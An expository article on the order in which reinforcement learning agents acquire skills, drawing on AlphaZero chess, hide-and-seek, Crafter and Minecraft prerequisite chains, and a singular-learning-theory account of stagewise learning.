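# The order in which self-play and reinforcement learning agents acquire strategies and concepts

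## How these agents are trained, and what an order of learning is

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. Agents that learn games this way often acquire skills in recognisable phases. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues found in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) that AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that taught itself chess, came to weigh material (the pieces each side has left) before king safety. Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues found in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019) that hiders in a simulated game of hide-and-seek learned to build forts out of boxes long before seekers learned to use ramps to get in.

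If researchers restarted the training from scratch, would the agents learn the same skills in the same order? And did people learn these games in that order, either individually as beginners or collectively over the centuries? Answering either question requires a clear definition of "order", which depends on how the training works.

### Reward, policy and value

Plaat (2020) defines the standard terms in the textbook *Learning to Play*. The environment is in some state *s*, which in chess is the position on the board. The agent takes an action *a*, which in chess is a move, and the environment enters a new state and returns a reward, a number that may be negative. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy, which nobody writes by hand. Ding (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes the central idea as specifying what the agent should want and leaving open how it should behave.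 In hide-and-seek, for example, the hiders receive +1 while no seeker can see any of them and −1 otherwise. The seekers receive the opposite, and neither team is rewarded directly for using boxes or ramps.

Rewards often come late. A chess program finds out whether it has won only when the game is over, so it helps to have an estimate of how things are going in the meantime. This estimate is the value function *V*(*s*), the future reward that the agent can expect from state *s* if it keeps to its policy. The values of neighbouring states have to fit together, and the Bellman equation expresses how:

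V(s) = R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

Here *a* is the action that the policy picks and *R* is the immediate reward. The sum runs over the states *s′* that might come next, each weighted by its probability *P*. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Chess is a simple case because each move leads to exactly one position, γ is 1, and every reward before the end of the game is 0, so the value of a position is the expected result.

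An agent also has to explore, because if it always takes the action with the best record so far, it may never find a better one. One common solution is to take the best known action 90 per cent of the time and a random action otherwise. Exploration affects the order of learning because an agent cannot learn what an action is worth before trying it or something similar. A skill that requires a long run of unlikely actions tends to come late for this reason alone.

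Chess has far too many positions for a table of values, so modern programs store the policy and the value function in a neural network, a mathematical function with very many adjustable parameters. Training changes the parameters little by little, and the network generalises from the positions it was trained on to similar ones.

### Self-play

*A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines self-play as agents interacting with copies or past versions of themselves. The opponent starts as weak as the agent and improves with it. Plaat describes the result as a curriculum that runs from easy to hard without a teacher arranging it. Baker and colleagues use "autocurriculum" for the sequence of new tasks that competing agents create for one another. The task therefore changes during training, and a skill may appear late either because it was hard to learn or because no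 earlier opponent had made it useful.

Some projects train more than one agent. Population-based training runs many agents at once and replaces the weak ones with altered copies of the strong ones, so settings such as the learning rate can change during training along with the agents' skills. In league training, agents play against a pool of current, past and specialised opponents, so they have to cope with many styles of play at once.

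### The AlphaZero training loop

In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), Silver, Hubert and colleagues gave AlphaZero the rules of the game and a network with random parameters. The settings below are from the million-step chess run that McGrath and colleagues later examined.

Given a position, the network produces a probability *p* for every move and a number *v* between −1 and 1, its estimate of the result. The probabilities are called the policy prior because they come before any search. In an untrained network they are close to uniform, so terrible moves get about as much weight as good ones.

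Monte Carlo tree search then improves on this first guess. For each move in a game it runs 800 simulations, each of which starts at the current position and works its way down a tree of possible continuations. At every position on the way it follows the move with the highest score. Plaat gives the scoring rule in essentially this form:

score(a) = wₐ / nₐ + C · p(a) · √n / (1 + nₐ)

The ratio wₐ / nₐ is the average value of the simulations that have gone through move *a*, nₐ is the number of those simulations, *n* is the number of simulations through the position, and *C* is a constant. The first part of the score favours moves that have turned out well. The second part favours moves with a high prior and shrinks as a move's visits increase. When a simulation reaches a position new to the tree, the network evaluates it, and the search passes that value back up the path. At the end, each move's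 share of the visits becomes its probability in a new set, π, which is usually better than *p*.

AlphaZero plays both sides of the game like this. For the first thirty plies (a ply is one player's move), it picks moves at random, with more visited moves more likely to be picked. After that, it plays the most visited move. It also mixes noise into the priors. This randomness keeps the games varied and is how AlphaZero explores. The finished game gets a result *z* of +1 for a win, 0 for a draw, or −1 for a loss.

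The games go into a buffer that holds the latest million positions, where new games push out old ones. Meanwhile the training proper goes on. Each training step takes 4,096 positions from the buffer and adjusts the network's parameters θ so as to reduce the loss

l = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

The squared term penalises a wrong forecast of the result. The middle term falls as the network's move probabilities approach those of the search, and the last term keeps the parameters from growing too large. After every 1,000 steps, the system starts using the latest network to play the games and saves a copy of it, called a checkpoint. The cycle then repeats with slightly better games. Researchers can later use the checkpoints to test what the network could do at step 16,000 or step 64,000.

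Several parts of this loop are random: the initial parameters, the noise, the moves drawn at random and the positions drawn from the buffer. A seed is the number that fixes a run's random choices. Runs that differ only in their seed are repetitions of the same experiment, but their results can be very different. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes work in which Henderson and colleagues changed only the seed and got learning curves that did not overlap. It also reports a finding by Agarwal and colleagues that, with five runs per task on a benchmark of Atari video games, a change that has no effect looks like an improvement in about half of all comparisons.

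Those results concern scores, and the order in which agents learn skills might vary less between runs. But the evidence on order usually comes from fewer than five runs. Baker and colleagues plot three seeds for their main result, and McGrath and colleagues traced chess concepts through two runs. The amount of computation required is probably part of the reason. In *AlphaZero*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) trained the original system on chess for about nine hours, using 5,000 of Google's specialised chips just to generate the games.

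### Onset, and why the threshold matters

To put skills in order, we need to know when the agent acquired each one. This is usually taken to be the skill's onset, the first checkpoint *t* at which some measure of the skill, *m*(*t*), reaches a stated threshold τ. Skill A comes before skill B if A has the earlier onset. If both skills reach the threshold between the same two consecutive checkpoints, their order can't be measured. A skill that the agent gains and later loses keeps its original onset.

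Under this definition, the result can depend on the threshold. The numbers in this table are invented, but they could be the share of test positions that an agent handles correctly.

| Training steps | Skill A | Skill B |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| 20,000 | 0.55 | 0.15 |
| 30,000 | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| 40,000 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| 50,000 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| 60,000 | 0.81 | 0.95 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the agent learns A first, at 20,000 steps against 30,000 for B. With a threshold of 0.8, it learns B first, at 40,000 steps against 60,000 for A. The agent starts improving at A earlier but improves at B faster, and saying that it "learned A before B" leaves out the faster improvement at B. The order depends on the threshold because the two curves cross. If A's curve had stayed above B's throughout, B could not have come first at any threshold.

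No natural threshold settles such cases. McGrath and colleagues score concepts from 0 to 1 and acknowledge that there is no clear line at which a concept counts as present, though they find a sharp jump more convincing than a slow climb. The scales also have to be comparable. Guessing alone can get half the answers right on a yes-or-no concept, so they rescale accuracy on those concepts to make guessing score 0 and perfection score 1. Even then, a score of 0.5 for king safety and a score of 0.5 for material may not represent the same degree of understanding.

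### Knowledge, behaviour and strength

To say when an agent acquires a strategy or concept, researchers also have to choose what to measure. They have looked inside the network, at what the agent does, and at how strongly it plays, and these measures can give different onsets.

Researchers look inside the network with a concept probe, a simple model trained to predict a human concept, such as whether a player can capture the enemy queen, from the network's internal activations. If the probe succeeds on positions it was not trained on, the activations contain the information in a form that is easy to read out. This does not mean that the network uses it. For example, McGrath and colleagues could read off each player's piece count at every point in training, because the network's input nearly contains it, but material began to influence the network's value estimates only at around 16,000 steps.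 The chess sequence at the start of this section concerns that influence on the value function, which a probe alone would not have revealed.

Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, kept the two apart on purpose. They studied an AlphaZero agent for Hex, a game in which each player tries to build a chain of pieces across the board, at 21 checkpoints. For every concept they trained probes, and they subtracted the accuracy that a probe reached on scrambled boards, which hold the same information but make no sense as Hex. They also built 100 test boards per concept, arranged so that an agent that uses a winning pattern correctly wins the game and one that fails to use it loses. (For cells that are not worth filling, they checked that the agent left them alone.)

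The agent began to improve on these tests about halfway through training, and it passed them earlier with search than with the policy network alone. This fits the training loop, in which the network learns to imitate the search. A behavior can therefore have two onsets, one with search and one without. The measured onset also depends on the threshold for passing, because the network's preference for the correct move had started to grow before it was strong enough to pass the tests.

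Playing strength is the easiest of the three to measure and the least informative about skills. Silver and colleagues plot it against training steps on the Elo scale, where the gap between two ratings predicts how the players will score against each other. A rising curve shows the order in which an agent overtakes known opponents, but not why it overtakes them. Baker and colleagues point out that such ratings do not distinguish learning a new skill from improving an old one. Reward is a worse measure because it may hardly change when two competing teams are both improving. In hide-and-seek, the hiders' reward kept falling even after they had found their last new defence.

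### When two runs count as the same

Suppose one run reaches skill A at 20,000 training steps and skill B at 40,000, and another reaches them at 60,000 and 120,000. Both runs learn the skills in the same order but at different times. Timing is more fragile than order because it depends on engineering choices. McGrath and colleagues note that standard chess openings, which AlphaZero begins to adopt at about 25,000 steps, would have appeared at a different point if the network that plays the games had been updated at a different rate. Comparisons with people can hardly be about timing either, because training steps cannot be converted into years of human play.

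Two runs may also learn things in the same order and at the same times, yet end up with different strategies. Of four AlphaZero runs with different seeds, two ended up strongly preferring one reply to the Ruy Lopez, a classic chess opening, and the other two preferred a different reply just as strongly. Chess theorists consider the replies about equally good, so a run could settle on either. Runs could also reach the same final strategy by different routes.

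A shared order is stronger evidence when more orders were possible. If either of two skills is equally likely to come first, two runs will match half the time by chance. Six skills can come in 720 orders, so a match between two runs would be striking. Fewer orders are possible in hide-and-seek, because hiders gain nothing from locking the ramps away until seekers have learned to use them, and seekers have little use for ramps until there is a fort to get into. When one skill depends on another in this way, the game itself determines part of the order, and any agent that gets far enough will repeat that part.

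## When the environment fixes the order: prerequisites in Crafter and Minecraft

A prerequisite graph shows which skills depend on which others. Each skill is a point, and an arrow runs from A to B if an agent cannot do B without first doing A. The graph allows an order of learning if no skill comes before one of its prerequisites.

If four skills A, B, C and D have no prerequisites among them, an agent can learn them in 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 orders. If A must come before B, and C before D, 6 orders remain, because half of the 24 put A before B and half of those put C before D. If the four skills form a single chain, only 1 order is possible.

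These counts determine how surprising it is when repeated runs agree. If the graph allows N equally likely orders, three runs agree by chance with probability 1/N², because the second and third must each match the first. This probability is 1/576 for four unrelated skills, 1/36 for two chains of two, and 1 for a single chain. Agreement between seeds is therefore evidence about learning only when the environment allows more than one order.

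Even there, the allowed orders are rarely equally likely. If one of two unrelated skills is much easier to stumble on, it will come first in nearly every run, and the runs will agree far more often than 1/N² suggests. (One theory holds that simple policies tend to come before complex ones, which would also make some orders likelier than others.)

An arrow in the graph also means that the two skills' curves can't cross if we measure each skill by its success rate, the share of games played from the start in which the agent manages it. If B is impossible without A, the agent manages A in every game where it manages B. A's curve therefore never falls below B's, and A's onset can't be later than B's at any threshold.

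### Why depth delays a skill

Suppose a task has three steps that must be done in order. An agent acting at random completes the first with probability 0.5 and, each time it reaches them, the second with probability 0.1 and the third with probability 0.05. It completes all three with probability 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.0025, or once in 400 episodes (an episode is one play of the game from start to finish). If the agent then masters the first two steps, it completes the third about once in 20 episodes, because it gets to try that step 20 times as often, even though the step is no easier.

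For this to happen, the agent needs a reward signal for the first two steps. If the environment rewards every step, the agent receives a reward in about half of its episodes from the start and can learn the later steps from there. If the environment rewards only the last step, the agent receives a reward in one episode out of 400 and has little to learn from. Adding a fourth step with probability 0.05 would reduce that to one in 8,000.

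Some steps are too unlikely for random play to produce. In the video game Minecraft, players dig up blocks and turn them into tools, and breaking a block requires holding down a button for hundreds of time steps. *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (*Nature*, 2025) gives the odds for an untrained agent that picks uniformly among 25 actions and already stands in front of a block of wood. It must pick the same action 400 times in a row, which has a probability of (1/25)⁴⁰⁰, or about 10⁻⁵⁶⁰. Everything else in the game would have to come after that first block. The researchers therefore made blocks break within a few time steps, as earlier projects had done.

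### Crafter

*Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities* (Hafner, 2021) introduced Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. Every episode takes place in a new random world of grassland, forest, lakes and caves. The agent has to eat, drink, sleep and fend off monsters, and can unlock 22 achievements. It earns a reward of +1 the first time it unlocks each achievement in an episode. It also loses 0.1 for each health point lost and gains 0.1 for each one recovered.

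Under the rules, many achievements require earlier ones. A player collects wood, places a table, makes a wood pickaxe beside it and can then mine stone and coal. Wood and stone make a stone pickaxe, which the player needs to mine iron, as the graph drawn in *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (2026) shows. Iron, coal and wood make an iron pickaxe if a table and a stone furnace stand nearby, and only an iron pickaxe can mine a diamond. *CODE-SHARP* (2026) counts up to nine tasks that must come before the diamond. These nine and the diamond can come in only 15 orders, because only the points at which the player mines coal and builds the furnace can vary, while the other eight tasks always come in the same order.

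Saplings form a separate chain, in which the player collects one, plants it and later eats the fruit. Drinking, eating a cow, waking up after sleep, and defeating zombies or skeletons require no other achievement. These rules still allow about 80 trillion orders for the full set of 22 achievements, or one in 14 million of the orders that would be possible without them.

Hafner trained PPO, Rainbow and DreamerV2 agents on these rewards, with 10 seeds each and 1 million steps per run. PPO and Rainbow are widely used general-purpose algorithms. DreamerV2 learns a model of the game and trains its policy on sequences generated by that model. For each achievement on the longest chain in the graph, the table gives the percentage of episodes in which each type of player unlocked it. The human figures come from 100 games by five people who knew the rules and had practised for several hours.

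| Depth | Achievement | Random play | Rainbow | PPO | DreamerV2 | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Collect wood | 24.4 | 74.9 | 83.0 | 92.7 | 100 |
| 2 | Place table | 4.4 | 52.3 | 66.1 | 85.7 | 100 |
| 3 | Make wood pickaxe | 0.3 | 4.8 | 21.1 | 59.6 | 100 |
| 4 | Collect stone | 0.0 | 0.2 | 3.0 | 42.7 | 100 |
| 5 | Make stone pickaxe | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 78 |
| 6 | Collect iron | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 53 |
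| 7 | Make iron pickaxe | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 26 |
| 8 | Collect diamond | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 12 |

The rules guarantee that success rates never rise down a column, but how fast they fall depends on the agent. Random play found wood in 24.4 per cent of episodes and placed a table in 4.4 per cent, or 18 per cent of those in which it found wood. It made a wood pickaxe in 0.3 per cent, or about 7 per cent of those in which it had a table. By the same arithmetic as in the three-step chain, if an agent always placed a table but was no better than random play at the next step, it would make a pickaxe in about 7 per cent of episodes instead of 0.3.

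Depth predicts success much less well when the achievements lie on different branches. DreamerV2 mined stone, at depth 4, in 42.7 per cent of episodes, but ate a cow, which has no prerequisites, in only 17.1 per cent. It ate a home-grown plant in 0.1 per cent, although that is only the third step of its chain. A sapling takes hundreds of time steps to ripen, and monsters can destroy it. The human experts ate a home-grown plant in only 8 games of 100, while they found a diamond in 12. Success rates can also differ widely between skills that become available at the same time. Once DreamerV2 had stone, it could put the stone back down, build a furnace or make a stone pickaxe. It put stone down in 29.0 per cent of all episodes, built a furnace in 1.8 per cent and made a stone pickaxe in 0.2 per cent. The pickaxe also needs wood and a nearby table, which the agent may have left behind by the time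 it reached the stone.

These percentages cover all of training, so they don't show when an agent learned a skill. An agent that learns a skill nine-tenths of the way through and then succeeds 90 per cent of the time gets about the same figure as one that succeeds 9 per cent of the time from the beginning. Hafner also plots each achievement against training steps, but the plots show only the average over the seeds and a shaded range, so two seeds could learn to drink and to eat in opposite orders without the plots revealing it.

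The 2021 scores are also far below what agents can do now. *CrafterDojo* (2025) describes a trained policy that beats the human expert on all 22 achievements. Such an agent has unlocked far more of the graph, so its training would be a better place to look for an order among the deep skills than runs in which no agent found iron.

### Minecraft

The longest well-studied chain leads to a diamond in Minecraft. The standard version of the task gives the agent a reward of +1 the first time it obtains each of twelve items in an episode. The player cuts a log, turns it into planks, and makes sticks, a crafting table and a wooden pickaxe. With the wooden pickaxe, the player mines cobblestone to make a stone pickaxe and a furnace. The player then mines iron ore with the stone pickaxe, smelts it into ingots in the furnace, and uses the ingots to make an iron pickaxe, which can mine the diamond. An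 episode lasts at most 30 minutes of game time, and experienced human players need about 20 minutes to get a diamond.

Minecraft's recipes allow only six orders for the twelve items, compared with 479 million if the items were unrelated. Sticks and the crafting table both need only planks, so either can come first. The furnace needs cobblestone, and the player can build it before the stone pickaxe, between the stone pickaxe and the iron ore, or after the iron ore. The order of the other items is fixed. If the six orders were equally likely, three runs would agree on all twelve items one time in 36, and the recipes would account for most of that agreement.

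Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, trained DreamerV3, the successor to DreamerV2, on this task with an unusually large number of seeds: 40, each run for 100 million steps. The earliest seed to collect all twelve items in one episode did so at 29.3 million steps. The median for the first diamond was 74 million steps, or about 42 days of play. Sixteen of the 40 seeds never collected the full set, and the most successful of the other 24 did so in six separate episodes. The recipes kept the order nearly constant across runs, but the time to reach the end of the chain varied by more than a factor of two.

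The *Nature* version used an improved agent, which found a diamond within 100 million steps with each of 10 random seeds. PPO, Rainbow and a third algorithm, IMPALA, reached the iron pickaxe in some runs but never found a diamond. In a revised preprint, Hafner and colleagues report average returns at the end of training of 9.1 for DreamerV3, 7.1 for IMPALA, 6.3 for Rainbow and 5.1 for PPO. The return is close to the number of items collected per episode. These very different algorithms progressed through the items in almost the same order, but some got further than others.

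Whether DreamerV3 learned to find diamonds depends on the threshold. If finding one diamond is enough, all 10 runs learned to do it. But at the end of training the agent found a diamond in only 0.4 per cent of episodes, so the average run did not meet a threshold of even 1 per cent.

The order of steps that the recipes leave open would be more informative about learning. The published curves average over seeds, so they can't show whether some seeds built a furnace before a stone pickaxe and others after, though the individual runs must have contained this information.

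### Hard and soft prerequisites

The arrows so far represent hard prerequisites, where the second skill is impossible without the first. For example, a player can't collect stone without a pickaxe. A soft prerequisite only makes another skill easier to find or carry out, and therefore more likely to occur.

Crafter has many soft prerequisites. The rules do not require a player to drink before mining a diamond, but a player who never drinks loses health and will probably die before finding one. Stone also helps a player fight and sleep. When Hafner trained DreamerV2 for 50 million steps, the agent learned to block skeletons' arrows with stones, to dig through walls and surprise skeletons from the side, and to close off cave entrances before zombies came out at night.

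Agents can break a soft order, and their success rates show that they did. Rainbow defeated skeletons in 0.7 per cent of episodes but collected stone in 0.2 per cent, so it must have beaten most of its skeletons without any stone. DreamerV2 defeated skeletons in 2.6 per cent and collected stone in 42.7 per cent. Swords make fights easier, but Rainbow defeated zombies in 39.6 per cent of episodes and made a wood sword in 9.8 per cent. PPO defeated zombies in 2.0 per cent and made a wood sword in 20.1 per cent. No such reversal occurs between wood and tables, or between tables and pickaxes, because the game enforces those prerequisites.

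Researchers sometimes remove the soft prerequisites. *Thinking with Patterns* (2026), a study of visual planning, uses a version of Crafter without hunger, thirst, tiredness, night or creatures. That leaves 14 of the 22 achievements, and the planner works through them in one fixed order. The hard rules allow 37,152 orders of those 14, so the fixed order is the researchers' choice and isn't evidence of the order an agent would find for itself.

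Whether a prerequisite is hard or soft depends on the details of the world. Agents in Minecraft normally need an iron pickaxe to get a diamond, but Hafner and colleagues mention that agents can occasionally get one by breaking a chest in a village. They did not count these episodes as full scores. The distinction also depends on what counts as a skill. *HERAKLES* (2025) modifies Crafter to make walking up to a tree a separate goal, whereas Hafner's graph has no such step before collecting wood. In games with opponents, the dependency may come from the opponent, as in hide-and-seek, where each new strategy answers the previous one.

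### Changing the order of the free skills

If the prerequisite graph doesn't fix the order of two skills, that order should depend on how the agent explores and what it is rewarded for. Hafner's experiments are a good test of this because, besides three agents trained with the game's rewards, he trained two that never saw those rewards and got a bonus for exploration instead. RND rewards an agent for reaching images that a network predicts badly, which tend to be images the network has rarely seen. Plan2Explore learns a model of the game and heads for imagined states from which it expects to learn the most. The table gives success rates, in per cent, for four achievements with no hard prerequisites.

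| Achievement | Random play | RND | Plan2Explore | Rainbow | PPO | DreamerV2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wake up | 93.6 | 7.8 | 47.8 | 93.3 | 92.5 | 92.8 |
| Collect sapling | 50.2 | 34.1 | 25.5 | 97.4 | 66.7 | 86.6 |
| Collect wood | 24.4 | 49.6 | 46.8 | 74.9 | 83.0 | 92.7 |
| Drink | 9.3 | 52.1 | 48.7 | 24.0 | 30.3 | 80.0 |

RND exactly reverses random play's ranking of the four achievements. A random player usually sleeps and wakes up at some point but seldom finds a lake, while the RND agent drinks more often than it does any of the other three and hardly ever wakes up, perhaps because sleeping offers too little that is new. Among the agents with rewards, Rainbow collects saplings more often than wood, while PPO and DreamerV2 collect wood more often. All six share the same order along the hard chain, though, with wood more frequent than tables, tables more frequent than wood pickaxes,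 and wood pickaxes more frequent than stone (or tied with it at zero). These rankings are by frequency over all of training, so they are only a rough guide to when each behavior first appears, but RND's complete reversal is hard to dismiss.

Reward shaping, which adds rewards for intermediate steps, can decide whether an agent gets through a chain of prerequisites at all. In *ARM-FM* (2025), the agent has to mine a diamond in Craftium, a three-dimensional world modelled on Minecraft, and the environment rewards only the diamond. *ARM-FM* used a language model to write a reward machine, a small program that tracks the agent's progress through the task and rewards it for completing each stage. With this addition, PPO consistently learned the whole sequence. The twelve rewards in the Minecraft task also reward intermediate steps, so DreamerV3 learned "from scratch" in the sense that it had no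 human demonstrations, though it still had guidance about which items matter.

A reward machine that rewards stages in a fixed order can also impose that order where the game's rules allow another. If it rewards the furnace only after the stone pickaxe, agents trained with different seeds will tend to learn the two in that order because of the reward machine rather than the rules.

The choice of practice goals also affects which skills an agent learns, even when the game's rules stay the same. CODE-SHARP starts without a list of the achievements and has a language model invent skills, building harder ones from those the agent already has. In Craftax-Classic, a faster version of Crafter, its median success rate across the 22 achievements was 94.8 per cent. ELLM, an earlier method, had a median of 8.1 per cent but an average of 39.8 per cent, because its agent did well on tasks with few prerequisites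 and rarely got beyond them.

A curriculum can let the agent practise a late skill before it has mastered the early ones. In *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026), a language model writes training levels and marks some achievements as already complete, for instance by putting a wood pickaxe in the agent's inventory at the start. The agent can then learn to mine stone without ever having made a pickaxe. In the ordinary game, it must still make the pickaxe first.

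The agent in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) learns Minecraft from a fixed dataset of recordings without playing, so it can learn about a late step without first reaching it by chance, provided the recordings include that step. When researchers test the agent, they guide it to the diamond with a fixed sequence of prompts, so they partly choose the order in which it collects the items.

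Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Anchor-and-Harvest Curriculum*, came close to a controlled experiment on the prerequisite graph itself. They used the full version of Craftax, which adds underground floors to Crafter and has 67 achievements. In their baseline, a language model wrote the training levels. A stricter version added a scheduler that had its own copy of the graph and made a skill a practice target only after each of its prerequisites had at some point reached a 30 per cent success rate. The stricter version also rejected levels that started on a floor the agent had not yet qualified for, and it added some further checks.

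The rule has the agent learn things in the order in which the game requires them. In the first round of runs, it left 27 of the 67 achievements locked, because success at entering the gnomish mines, on the second floor down, never got above 20 per cent. This hardly affected the total score, which averaged 43.9 for the three baseline runs and 44.0 for the three with the scheduler. But towards the end of training, the baseline agents defeated a gnome warrior in 15.1 per cent of episodes, against 1.6 per cent with the scheduler, and ate a bat in 14.1 per cent, against 0.5 per cent. On both skills, every baseline run beat every run with the scheduler.

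Zhu and colleagues then edited the scheduler's graph without changing the game. In one version, three skills that belong to the mines became available after the agent had entered the dungeon, the floor above. In another, they shuffled the arrows at random while keeping the number of arrows at each skill the same. Each version restored the deep skills in all three of its runs, while the original graph restored them in none of three. "Restored" meant beating the success rates of one of the scheduled runs on four skills. The repaired version also differed in one other setting, which may have contributed to its result.

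The shuffled graph is wrong about the game, so its success can hardly have come from better information about what depends on what. More likely, it allowed practice that the correct graph had prevented. A further experiment supports this explanation. When Zhu and colleagues kept the original graph and removed only the rule about starting floors, the deep skills again came back in all three runs. In one pair of runs they examined closely, the number of gnome-warrior tasks starting in the mines or deeper rose from 0 out of 25 to 32 out of 33.

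The paper also reports when each run first passed the 30 per cent threshold for entering the mines, which makes it one of the few studies with onsets for individual runs. Three of the six runs with an altered graph passed the threshold, at sessions 134, 137 and 146 of 151. No run with the original graph passed it, and the best reached 27.8 per cent. With a threshold of 25 per cent, at least four of the original-graph runs would also have had an onset.

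## Simple policies before complex ones: a theory and its test

Prerequisites don't determine the order in which agents learn many skills. In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) propose that the order also depends on how complex each policy is for the network to represent. They predict that training will start with simple policies that perform badly and move in sudden steps to complex policies that perform well. Their argument extends singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for models, such as neural networks, in which many parameter settings can produce the same behavior.

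### Regret and the local learning coefficient

The theory measures performance by regret, the shortfall from the best achievable return. If *R*(*w*) is the average return of a network with parameters *w*, its regret is

G(w) = R_max − R(w)

where *R*_max is the highest average return that any parameters give. An optimal policy has a regret of 0.

The local learning coefficient, λ, measures complexity by how precisely the parameters have to be set. Suppose the network is at a local minimum of regret, where no small change to the parameters lowers it. Consider all the nearby settings whose regret is higher by at most ε. As ε shrinks, the volume of these settings shrinks roughly in proportion to ε to the power λ. Cutting ε to a tenth leaves a hundredth of the volume if λ is 2, but only a ten-billionth if λ is 10. A simple policy therefore performs almost as well after many small changes to the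 parameters, while a complex one needs most of the parameters to be set precisely.

### How the balance shifts

The theorem is about an idealised learner that gives every possible parameter setting a weight and updates the weights as data come in, rather than training a single network. These weights are called the posterior. After *n* episodes, the weight of a setting *w* is proportional to exp(−n Gₙ(w)) φ(w), where Gₙ(w) is the regret of *w* estimated from those episodes and φ(w) is its initial weight.

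To find out how much weight a whole policy gets, we add up the weights in a small region *U* around a local minimum *w*₀. The result is proportional to exp(−Fₙ(U)), where

Fₙ(U) = n Gₙ(w₀) + λ(U) log n + smaller terms

*F* acts as a cost, since a lower *F* means more weight. The regret term grows in proportion to *n*, while the complexity term grows only with its natural logarithm, so complexity matters most early on and regret matters most later. If one policy has a regret lower by δG but a coefficient higher by δλ, it takes over at the value *n*\* for which

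n\* / log n\* = δλ / δG

For example, if a simple policy has regret 0.02 and coefficient 2, and an optimal policy has regret 0 and coefficient 10, then δλ / δG is 8 / 0.02 = 400, which gives an *n*\* of about 3,200.

| Episodes *n* | Cost of the simple policy (0.02*n* + 2 log *n*) | Cost of the optimal policy (10 log *n*) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 33.8 | 69.1 |
| 3,000 | 76.0 | 80.1 |
| 3,500 | 86.3 | 81.6 |
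| 10,000 | 218.4 | 92.1 |

The switch is abrupt because the weights depend exponentially on the costs. At 3,000 episodes the simple policy has about 57 times the weight of the optimal one, but by 3,500 the optimal policy has about 110 times the weight of the simple one. The switch comes sooner when the simple policy has a higher regret. If its regret were 0.2 instead of 0.02, the optimal policy would overtake it after about 215 episodes.

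The formula allows the learner to skip a stage. Suppose we add a third policy with a coefficient of 6. If its regret is 0.005, it has the lowest cost for a while, between the simple policy and the optimal one. If its regret is 0.015, it never has the lowest cost, because the optimal policy's cost drops below the simple policy's before the third policy's does. The formula doesn't allow a reversal, since the regret of the lowest-cost policy never rises as *n* grows.

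### The gridworld experiment

Elliott and colleagues tested these predictions on a task in which a mouse looks for cheese on an 11 × 11 grid. The mouse moves one cell at a time and earns a reward of 1 for reaching the cheese, discounted by γ for every step after the first. In a fraction α of episodes the cheese is equally likely to be in any cell, and in the rest it is in the top-left corner. The agent is a 15-layer convolutional network that takes the whole grid as input. It learns by REINFORCE, a basic algorithm that makes actions more likely when a high return follows them. Each run lasted about 8,100 training steps on 9,600 parallel copies of the environment.

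The mouse and cheese can be arranged in only 14,520 ways, so the researchers could calculate the regret exactly. To estimate the coefficient, they let a trained network's parameters wander around their starting point and multiplied the average rise in regret by 1,000. They did this for 25 seeds with α = 0.6 and γ = 0.98. The regrets in the table follow from the rules of the task at these settings.

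| Phase | What the mouse does | Regret | Mean coefficient (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moves up or left with equal probability, wherever it is | 0.51 | 28 (6) |
| 2b | Takes a shortest path to the top-left corner, through the cheese if it is on the way | 0.37 | 126 (47) |
| 3 | Takes a shortest path to the cheese | 0 | 329 (85) |

Phase 2a is a version of 2b that ignores the cheese. The agent stayed in each phase for a long time, then changed quickly to the next. At each change the regret dropped and the coefficient jumped, a pattern the paper calls "opposing staircases". The researchers detected all three phases in 23 of the 25 runs. However, they had chosen these settings because both transitions appeared in the largest share of runs, so 23 out of 25 overstates how common the sequence is in general.

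They also trained 14 or 15 seeds at each of twelve combinations of α and γ. With γ = 0.99 and α at 0.6 or 0.7, the agent always skipped phase 2b and went straight from phase 1 to phase 3. With γ = 0.98 and α = 0.7, only some runs skipped it. The paper reports no run that went through the phases in reverse. A few runs passed through another policy, which was optimal for about half of the arrangements.

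These skips are consistent with the cost formula. When γ is close to 1, wasted steps reduce the return only slightly, so going directly to the corner is hardly better than drifting there. When α is high, the cheese is more often somewhere else, so the agent gains more from learning to find it. Both changes make phase 2b less worthwhile relative to phase 3. At α = 1 the corner is no longer special, and the intermediate phases don't occur.

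The timing of the move from phase 1 to phase 2b also depended on the settings. With α at 0.6, the paper's fitted formula gives about 740 training steps for γ = 0.97 and 990 for γ = 0.98.

The coefficient might just be regret in another form, since disturbing a policy's parameters can do more damage when the policy is good. Elliott and colleagues ruled out a linear relation between the two (p ≈ 0.0001), but their test doesn't rule out a curved one. They found better evidence by estimating the coefficient only on episodes with the cheese in the corner, where phases 2b and 3 both have zero regret. The estimate was much noisier, but it often still changed abruptly between the two phases. In every run, the coefficient also fell gradually during phase 3 while the policy hardly changed, so it didn't simply rise in steps.

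### From the theorem to gradient descent

The idealised learner can move its posterior weight to any region of parameter space, but gradient descent changes one network a little at a time, so it can only reach policies along a path of small improvements. To connect the two, Elliott and colleagues treat *n* as the number of episodes seen so far and assume that each plateau in training corresponds to a region where the posterior would concentrate. They describe the exact relationship between the two as an open problem.

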